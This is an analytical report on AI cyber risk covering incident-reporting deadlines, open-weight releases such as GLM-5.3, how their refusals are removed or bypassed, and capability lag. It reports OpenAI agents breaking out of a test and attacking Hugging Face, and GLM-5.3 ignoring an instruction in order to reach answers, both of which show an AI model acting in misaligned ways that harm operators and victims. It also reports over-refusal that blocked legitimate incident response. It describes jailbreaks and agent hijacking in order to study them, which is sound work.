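Outsiders can't check most of this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the framework. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

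### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Laws on incident reporting are more predictable because they set the time limit in advance. California's SB 53, a law in effect since 1 January 2026, gives large developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If there is an imminent threat, they must alert law enforcement within 24 hours, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

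New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets specific deadlines for these reports depending on the harm.

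| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not in force until 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2025 for new general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | In use by companies that have signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

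These are deadlines for telling the authorities, and a developer can meet them all without fixing anything. They also start late. Amazon's jailbreak had caused no known injury or damage, so California's law probably would not have required a report. Even if it had, a 15-day period starting on 11 June would have ended on 26 June, when Mythos 5 was already coming back.

California defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes cases where a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured or killed, and cases where a catastrophic risk materializes. The Assembly's analysis describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

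In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, which also reports that a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. LawAI considers it far from clear whether the attack would have triggered the California, New York or Illinois reporting laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as an advocate of stricter rules. A shorter deadline would have made no difference in this case, because the reporting period never began. California would gain more from a broader definition of reportable incidents that covers serious intrusions without injuries.

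California exempts individual reports from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), so the public also has to wait for the state's first annual summary. That is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Until then, other developers can't use these reports to check their own models for the same fault unless the company involved discloses it.

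### When open-weight models are exempt

The White House framework excludes open-weight models and does not restrict them after release. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, argues in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never suited to Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government. Other experts quoted in the article worry that it could help Chinese developers compete, because it burdens only their closed American rivals.

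Kimi K2.7 or older closed models that stayed online could have given an attacker the same help that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, so the exemption probably cancelled most of the shutdown's benefit for that kind of help. The order could have reduced risk only by preventing someone from extending the jailbreak to abilities that other models lacked. This was a real possibility, but the safeguards had survived long attempts to do that, and the order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders.

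The case for government review of a closed model is stronger when that model is clearly ahead of open-weight ones. Open-weight models trail by months in hacking, and during those months a flaw in the leading model's safeguards gives attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere. Open-weight models also tend to have weak safeguards. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and sensitive biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test. Once an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 matches a closed model's ability, strict rules for the closed model protect very little.

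A review that delays release also uses up some of this lead. If open-weight developers catch up at their own pace, four to seven months after a closed model is ready, a full 30-day review takes up between a seventh and a quarter of the time trusted partners would have had to repair their software with that model. The loss is smaller if open-weight developers learn by copying the released model's answers, because the review then delays them too. The loss could also be worth accepting if officials find a serious flaw. But the government could avoid much of it by letting a few defenders start work during the review.

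The case for reviewing a model's own behaviour remains just as strong. If a closed model tends to break out of its tests, a month of outside review can prevent damage regardless of what Moonshot or Z.ai publishes.

Incident reporting works poorly for open-weight models even where the law applies to their developers. Anthropic can search its records for signs of an attack, but a company that has published its weights can't see what people do with their copies, so it may never discover an incident it would have to report. The US government has considered restrictions on Chinese models, including limits on American companies that host them and a public advisory against using them. These measures could reduce how many American businesses depend on the models, but they would not stop an attacker who has already downloaded one.

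## Open-weight releases: what can no longer be patched

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for every user within five hours of receiving the export control order. Z.ai cannot do the same with GLM-5.3, because anyone can download the weights and run them without connecting to the company. By 2 September, about a week after publication, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Many of these were probably repeat or automatic downloads, but even a few hundred separate copies would be too many to recall.

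### Controls that depend on the server

The developer of a hosted model receives every request and sends every answer. Most safeguards that work after release rely on this, and a developer that publishes the weights loses them for every copy it doesn't run itself:

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
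| Account bans | A banned user loses access, at least under that name | There is no account to ban |
| Safety classifiers | They check every request, and users can't switch them off | The developer can publish a classifier too, but users decide whether to run it |
| Withdrawal | The model stops working for everyone | Official downloads stop, but existing copies keep working |
| Updates | Everyone gets the new version | Only people who choose to install the new version get it |

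Companies that publish a model often also sell a hosted version, where all these controls still work. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). Only the training is part of the model that people download. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It can enforce that rule on its own service, but someone who fails the check can still download the weights.

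A licence gives the developer some legal control. The GLM-5.3 licence lets people use, change and sell the model almost freely, but noze describes one condition. A company that offers the model to others as a service must pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially if its group has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. The review could matter because a large cloud company might otherwise offer an unprotected model to millions of customers. But the condition exempts smaller hosting firms and people who run the model themselves, and criminals are unlikely to obey the licence. GLM-5.3-Flash doesn't carry the condition.

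The loss of updates changes how much a good safeguard is worth. A hosted model is exposed only from the discovery of a bypass until the developer's fix. A downloaded copy stays exposed for good once somebody finds a bypass, because an attacker won't install a version that refuses more. Suppose the first bypass takes *f* days, and the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere for *T* days. Then

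share of the useful period exposed = 1 − *f* / *T*

GLM-5.2 was Z.ai's strongest open-weight model for about ten weeks before GLM-5.3 replaced it. With *T* at 70 days, a safeguard that lasts 3 days leaves the model exposed for 96% of the period, and one that lasts 30 days leaves it exposed for 57%. Hardening a model before publication could therefore be worthwhile if the safeguards lasted weeks, but so far they have lasted only days.

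### Safeguards inside the weights

Every downloaded copy of a model comes with all the effects of its training, including gaps in knowledge from data filtering, general dispositions and refusals. Refusals are the easiest of these to remove because the model still has the underlying abilities.

People who remove refusals from a downloaded copy also work under much better conditions than someone who attacks a hosted model. They can try as often as they like without anyone noticing, and the copy never changes, so a method that works today will still work next year. Once one person succeeds, others can download the result.

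According to Vonk's summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), Anthropic found that removing GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused between 2% and 12%, with no loss of ability on science questions. An attacker would also have to rent or own data-centre hardware to run the model, which has 753 billion parameters. Over a few months, this could easily cost more than removing the refusals.

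Some protections survive publication well because the person running the model wants to keep them. One is resistance to agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document take control of an AI agent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on that model. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI developed specifically for it, though not as long as closed American models. A company that uses GLM-5.2 to read its email would want to keep this protection. Refusals survive less well because the person they are meant to stop controls the copy.

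### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Until then, only selected partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

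Accounts date the release of the weights to either 25 or 28 August. noze, which checked the model's download page on 2 September, gives the 25th and says the weights came three days before Z.ai's deadline. The 28th is two weeks after the announcement, so accounts that use it may be repeating the planned date. The 25th is better supported, although Z.ai could have uploaded the files a few days before making them public. The wait therefore lasted 11 days, or 14 at most.

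Versions without the refusals were online within days of the release, according to Vonk. By early September, anything Z.ai had added to the model's refusals in August no longer protected against people who knew where to find those versions. Z.ai acknowledged on launch day that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, Axios reported.

The delay makes more sense as a head start for defenders. Z.ai's partners could look for flaws in their own software before everyone else got the model, and the company offered to scan the code of open-source projects. On launch day it opened a disclosure site, where it credits its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. It rates over 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high in severity. But 11 days is very little time to fix flaws and get the fixes installed. Anthropic's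 first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got Fable 5, and Fable 5 came with classifiers that Anthropic could keep improving.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the online school DeepLearning.AI, describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary and those at OpenAI and Anthropic as permanent. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the companies' best hacking models. "Permanent" overstates it, since both companies have widened access over time. They can also narrow it again, which Z.ai can't do.

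### How well the safeguards held

A month after the release, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team concluded that Z.ai's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledged that defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

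Anthropic tried three techniques 50 times each, and they worked in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts. With only 50 attempts, the true rate behind the lowest figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. The comparison with Claude is of limited use because two of the techniques need more control over the model than Anthropic gives its customers, so they could not have worked on a hosted Claude model, however it was trained. Only the technique with the 64% rate directly tested the two companies' safeguards against each other. The other results show the advantage of hosting a model, which Z.ai would also have if it had kept GLM-5.3 on its own servers.

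Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative to Anthropic's products. Vonk points out that a company that never publishes its weights profits from the conclusion that closed models are safer. He adds that Anthropic called the model "released without meaningful safeguards" and did not mention the two-week wait. Both descriptions of the release can be accurate, since Z.ai may have worked hard on safeguards that were easy to remove.

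The US government's assessment of GLM-5.3, which CAISI published on 17 September, supports only part of Anthropic's account. CAISI called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models. The figures Vonk reports from the assessment measure hacking ability, not safeguards, so they neither confirm nor contradict the bypass rates.

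*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, an independent company that tests AI models for security risks, asked the officially released model to carry out 13 simulated attacks on computer networks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. If the model will attempt such tasks when asked, an attacker may not need to bypass its safeguards.

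CAISI had seen a similar pattern in GLM-5.2 in July. It gave the model 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model then refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise criminal intent when the user states it, but an attacker can leave it unstated. The developer of a hosted model also struggles to tell attackers from defenders, but it can check the account's history and the user's identity.

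GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. SaferAI's tests found no refusals in either hacking or biology, which looks harsher than CAISI's results. The two organisations asked different questions, and SaferAI's hacking tasks were probably closer to CAISI's exploit tasks than to its openly malicious requests.

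| Tester | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-writing tasks | Refused none |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive hacking and sensitive biology | Refused none |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Three bypass techniques in simulated settings | 64%, 92% and 100% succeeded |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 simulated network attacks | Refused none |

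CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its hosted service, and compared it with American models as the public gets them, with classifiers. This is the right comparison for judging what an attacker faces, but it can't show which company is better at teaching a model to refuse. CAISI also describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and didn't modify the weights.

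Irregular also found a misalignment problem in GLM-5.3. In one set of tests, the model was told not to reproduce code from memory but repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. A company that gives such a model access to its systems can't be sure that it will respect other restrictions. Z.ai can try to train this habit out of its next model, and the update has a good chance of working because honest users want an agent that follows instructions. Some will still keep the old version for a long time, especially if they would have to adapt the new one to their own data again. Publishing weights therefore makes patches less effective against misalignment and almost useless against deliberate misuse.

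### Testing what a retrained model could do

A developer that expects people to remove a model's safeguards can measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. To simulate a skilled attacker with a large budget, the company retrained the larger model to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested the result.

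The retrained model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold in both subjects. It also performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier and had also rated below "High". It slightly outperformed other companies' open-weight models on some biology tests, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance what people could already download. The company published the weights based on these findings.

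This test is much more useful than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests on release day. If a retrained model isn't dangerous, it matters little how quickly someone removes the refusals, and if it is, two weeks of extra refusal training won't help. Z.ai would have learned more about the risk of publishing GLM-5.3 from a test like OpenAI's than from any measurement of the model's refusals.

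A worst-case test still depends on what the developer knows how to do at the time. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June and two months later announced GLM-5.3, which further post-training of the same base had made much better at writing exploits. A test in June could have predicted this only if Z.ai had already done equivalent training. Since Z.ai was surprised by how quickly the hacking ability grew, it would probably have underestimated the worst case. The developer also tests only once, and attackers' tools improve in the years afterward.

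A developer can allow for this by publishing only when the retrained model falls well short of the threshold. Developers can currently only guess how large the margin should be. GLM's jump suggests a large margin for hacking, where post-training has produced quick gains. The margin could perhaps be smaller for a subject the developer has filtered out of the training data, because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge as well as remove the refusals.

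### The case for publishing

Users can run a published model independently of its developer, which makes it impossible to recall but is also a large part of its appeal. Vonk, who usually recommends running models locally, likes that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. In the June shutdown, security teams lost Mythos 5 overnight, whereas a team with downloaded weights could have kept working.

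Local use also keeps data private. A company investigating a break-in has to examine logs that contain passwords, customer records and details of its own weaknesses, and it may not want to send them to another firm. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, after a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems. Axios reports that it used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests. A classifier may fail to distinguish the traces of an attack from a request to carry one out.

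Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so it was more likely than most companies to have one ready and to tell people about it. Its experience still shows a weakness in restricted access. Even under Anthropic's newer access tiers, a company that applies after discovering an intruder could wait two days for a decision, and many small organisations will not think to apply earlier.

Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control those tools. The argument suits its commercial interests, but Project Glasswing left out nearly all the organisations that Anthropic thought would need them. Open-weight models are also often much cheaper to use. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article republished by ChinaTechNews, suggests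 that GLM-5.3 could give companies a cheaper way to search their systems for hidden flaws.

Open weights also help researchers. CAISI and Irregular could test Z.ai's models without the company having any say over what they ran or published. Outsiders need the weights to run experiments that change a model's parameters, such as attempts to make safeguards harder to remove. The automated alignment researchers that Chen and colleagues built also worked on small open models.

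Some of these benefits don't require publishing the most capable model. Few individuals can run GLM-5.3 on their own hardware, and much private use needs only a small, specialized model. Vonk himself runs image generation and dictation locally. Research on safeguards can often start with small models, although the results may not carry over to large ones. For these uses, developers can publish models that add very little risk.

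Defence against hackers is the hard case because defenders need the same ability that makes the model dangerous. Developers of hosted models could meet more of this need by approving people faster and blocking less legitimate work, but they can't match the privacy of open weights or guarantee that the model will stay available. Once the weights are published, whether they help defenders more than attackers depends largely on who uses them first, and the developer has little influence over that.

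### Decisions before publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer patch that model against misuse, so it has to do everything it can with the other two levers before release. In training, it can limit what the model learns, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot discovers next month that it missed something, it can correct its next model but not the copies people have already downloaded.

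The developer also chooses when to publish the weights, and it doesn't have to do so on the day it starts selling access. It could first host the model for several months, watch how people attack it, fix the faults that honest users report and repeat its worst-case tests with newer methods. If all goes well, it can still publish the weights, but after that it can never go back to being the only host. The drawback of waiting is that people who need a private or permanent copy have to do without, and a competitor may win them over. But Z.ai's 11 to 14 days were too short to learn much about how outsiders would use the model, particularly as only selected partners had access.

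The developer can decide not to publish the model, or to publish a weaker version and keep the stronger one on its servers. Only this reliably keeps a dangerous ability out of the weights the company releases. It does little to prevent misuse once an equally capable open-weight model is available elsewhere. But if the model would be the first open-weight model with that ability, the developer decides when any attacker can download it.

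## When others disclose or match a capability

A developer that keeps its strongest model on its own servers can't control how long the model's abilities stay rare. Competitors build similar models on their own schedules, and others may reveal what the model can do before its developer wants them to. Defenders' time to prepare is limited by capability lag, the time until attackers can download a model that has the same ability and lacks effective safeguards.

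### Measuring the lag

Capability lag is the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given test score and the release of the first open-weight model to reach it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The first closed model to reach 150 points on the index was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and the first open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026. The lag at 150 points is therefore 256 days.

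If the threshold is raised to 151 points, GPT-5 no longer counts, because it scored exactly 150. The first closed model above the threshold is then Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, while Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, is still the first open-weight model. Raising the threshold by one point therefore cuts the lag by more than three months, to five months (153 days). The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

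An average is less sensitive to such accidents. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it reported four months, or 8 points, for the period since January. Because one point can matter so much, the increase is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. Both lags calculated above are longer than either average, so the average is a poor guide to any particular ability.

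Epoch finds that open-weight models have a longer lag in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, is at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

AISI got two different estimates of how far the earlier GLM-5.2 lagged behind closed models. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, it did about as well as closed models from four months before. In simulated network attacks with many steps, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's range of four to seven months therefore combines two measurements and is not a margin of error. AISI trusts the longer figure less because it has only a few simulated networks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six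 to ten months.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks, posted on an online forum, found that the lag was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be training on the public questions, or adjusting their models until they do well on them, which would make the models look better than they are. Scores on the private tests, on the other hand, may be too low. To keep the questions private, researchers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores.

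| Measured by | Test | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | Leading models up to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
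| Forum analysis | Public benchmarks | Leading models in 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Forum analysis | Private benchmarks | Leading models in 2026 | 8 to 10 |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking than in general ability. Overall, the model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, while on hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Epoch's two indexes could suggest the opposite, that hacking skill spreads more slowly than general ability.

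CAISI and Epoch also disagree about GLM-5.3. CAISI estimates that it trails closed models by about four months, which puts it level with those of April, while Epoch's estimate puts it level with those of about February. The difference matters because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out in April and brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

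All these estimates cover leads that have already ended. When a closed model sets a record, nobody can measure how long the record will last. Release dates also leave out the weeks or months before release when only the developer has the model.

The lag also doesn't account for price. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. An open-weight model that arrives months late may be the first one an attacker can afford to run at scale.

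### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 or 28 August, 140 or 143 days later. This interval is the capability lag only if GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic tested both models on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3*, the Donweb blog's summary of Anthropic's findings. On 100 tasks from one of Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

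The difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 6 percentage points higher for Mythos Preview to 3 points higher for GLM-5.3. The real uncertainty is larger, because ExploitBench contains only 41 flaws and the models must have tried each one repeatedly.

Anthropic also had an expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

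Other results put GLM-5.3 further behind. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78%. On another test, with six hours per task, GLM-5.3 built 130 exploits and Mythos 5 built 247. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI considers it only modestly better (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026), so its extra ability can't explain the whole gap.

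Scoring may explain more of the discrepancy, because ExploitBench percentages include credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic's comparison counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 may finish nearly as many exploits as Mythos Preview but get stuck earlier on the rest. Z.ai and Anthropic may also have given the models different amounts of time or different tools.

GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, 84.5% to 83.8%. However, Epoch AI suspects that the best models have almost reached the highest score the test allows, so the test can no longer separate them.

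Longer attacks seem to be harder for GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, so its average success rate was at most 23%. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, also by Irregular. If the two sets of scenarios are similar, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview.

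Within 20 weeks, an open-weight model appears to have nearly matched Mythos Preview at exploiting known browser flaws, but not at carrying out a whole attack. Even this partial match came early. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, even closed models would not have reached its level until about November.

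Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. In the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched that code, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was better than those tools. Anthropic's lead was thus mainly in turning flaws into attacks, and other developers may not have been far behind in finding them.

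### Kimi K3 and the closed rivals

In July, open-weight models had looked much further behind. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 flaws, where the most serious outcome is running code of the model's own choosing. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in only one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven.

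The institutes published these results on 23 July, about five weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* presented them as a hint that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. Anthropic's September results weaken that argument considerably. Kimi K3's failure was good evidence of that model's abilities, but Z.ai was already training a model that would do much better.

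The best closed models differed almost as widely. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome with 18 different flaws and GPT-5.5 with one, according to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*. Some observers still thought the two models were about equal. Epoch AI explains that many early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or tests that were too easy to separate the models.

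By 23 June an improved version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised hacking model, outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If those benchmarks are representative, a closed competitor needed at most 11 weeks to match Mythos Preview. The danger depends on who can use the competitor's model. OpenAI limits its best hacking models to registered organisations, so an attacker gains much less from them than from downloadable weights.

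### How competitors catch up

A competitor can develop the same capability itself, and the leading developer can do very little about that. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving an existing model more practice. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it used AI agents to build them. Another agent checked that the tasks were solvable and graded the results. If agents can do this work well, each generation of models makes the next one cheaper to train, including for companies that started behind.

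A shortage of chips can slow independent work. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive leading model. Two months later, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a widely used index of general ability, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The shortage may matter less for improving an existing model than for training a much larger one. Governments and chipmakers control the supply of chips, and an AI developer can at most lobby them.

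Distillation is easier to obstruct because the copier needs access to the original model to collect its answers. The developer can limit each customer's usage, look for accounts that collect answers systematically, and block suspicious requests, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

Kimi K3's results look like what one would expect if such blocking works. Its score on the general index was also 60, but on ExploitBench it got 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on other models' answers would learn plenty about ordinary programming but much less about exploits, which the hosted models tend to refuse to write. This is plausible, but Moonshot could also have spent less effort on security.

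Blocking a model's answers can't stop a competitor whose own model can learn the skill by practice, as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro did. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's results, though Z.ai had little chance to copy that model because Anthropic had restricted it to Project Glasswing. Z.ai could still have copied other models.

If someone stole the weights, the lag would shrink to almost nothing. The thief would have the finished model without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the hosted version. A developer has more control over theft than over any other way others could catch up, because it decides which employees and computers can reach the weights and how well to guard them. Adding customers to a hosted model carries less risk of theft, because they send requests and never receive the weights. Good security can't rule out theft, especially by a government, but a developer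 that spends more on security benefits even if its competitors don't do the same.

Competitors also learn from published research. A developer can keep its own training methods secret but can't stop universities from publishing theirs. ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University and gives every developer a way to check whether its model is getting better at exploits. Z.ai and Moonshot publish the weights of their trained models, which can save others most of the work.

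Developers want competitors to copy their safeguards, and secrecy makes that harder. But the same finding can help both careful and careless developers. Moonshot's account of what made K3.1 Pro better at hacking can help a careful developer decide which exercises to remove, but a careless one could use it to choose which to add. The lesson was fairly obvious, so publishing it probably did more good than harm.

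A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This may well be right in the long run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models small enough for consumer hardware were matching the best models from a year or less before. But blocking distillation or preventing a theft could still give defenders some extra months, and the better defences that the commentary recommends take time to build.

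### When others reveal a capability

People can learn that a model has a dangerous ability long before they can use it. A developer controls its own announcements, but outside tests, competitors' statements, press reports and accidents can reveal the ability earlier or in more detail than the developer would like.

The tests of Kimi K3 came out a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for publishing the weights. This gave defenders an independent measurement before attackers could download the weights. Four days is far too little time to fix much software, but an earlier test would have required Moonshot's cooperation.

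Competitors have their own reasons to draw attention to a model. Defenders learn from their warnings what to expect, but attackers also learn which free model is worth trying. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He revealed little, since Z.ai had already advertised the model's scores. Six weeks later, Anthropic published much more detailed tests, which added evidence that the model could build complete attacks. By then, people had been able to download it for a month.

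Leaks and accidents follow no schedule. The Wall Street Journal described the internal tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, and the public learned how capable OpenAI's unreleased agents were at hacking after those agents broke into Hugging Face. Both events gave outsiders information about models that OpenAI had not released, though neither gave competitors the weights or a training method.

Developers have begun to give up some control over disclosure voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations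 publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These powers should be enough to protect a training method or an unrepaired flaw. They are less suited to hiding the existence of a dangerous ability, presumably by design. So a developer with evaluators inside the company has to assume that the ability may become public before the developer is ready to release the model, and should start preparing defenders as soon as its own tests reveal the problem. The developer still decides whether to admit the evaluators.

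### Whether announcements speed up competitors

Announcing a capability warns defenders, but it could also leave them less time to prepare if it makes competitors pursue the capability sooner. This is plausible because an announcement shows that the capability is achievable, and a programme such as Project Glasswing shows that important customers want it. But direct evidence is scarce because companies rarely reveal when they started a project or why.

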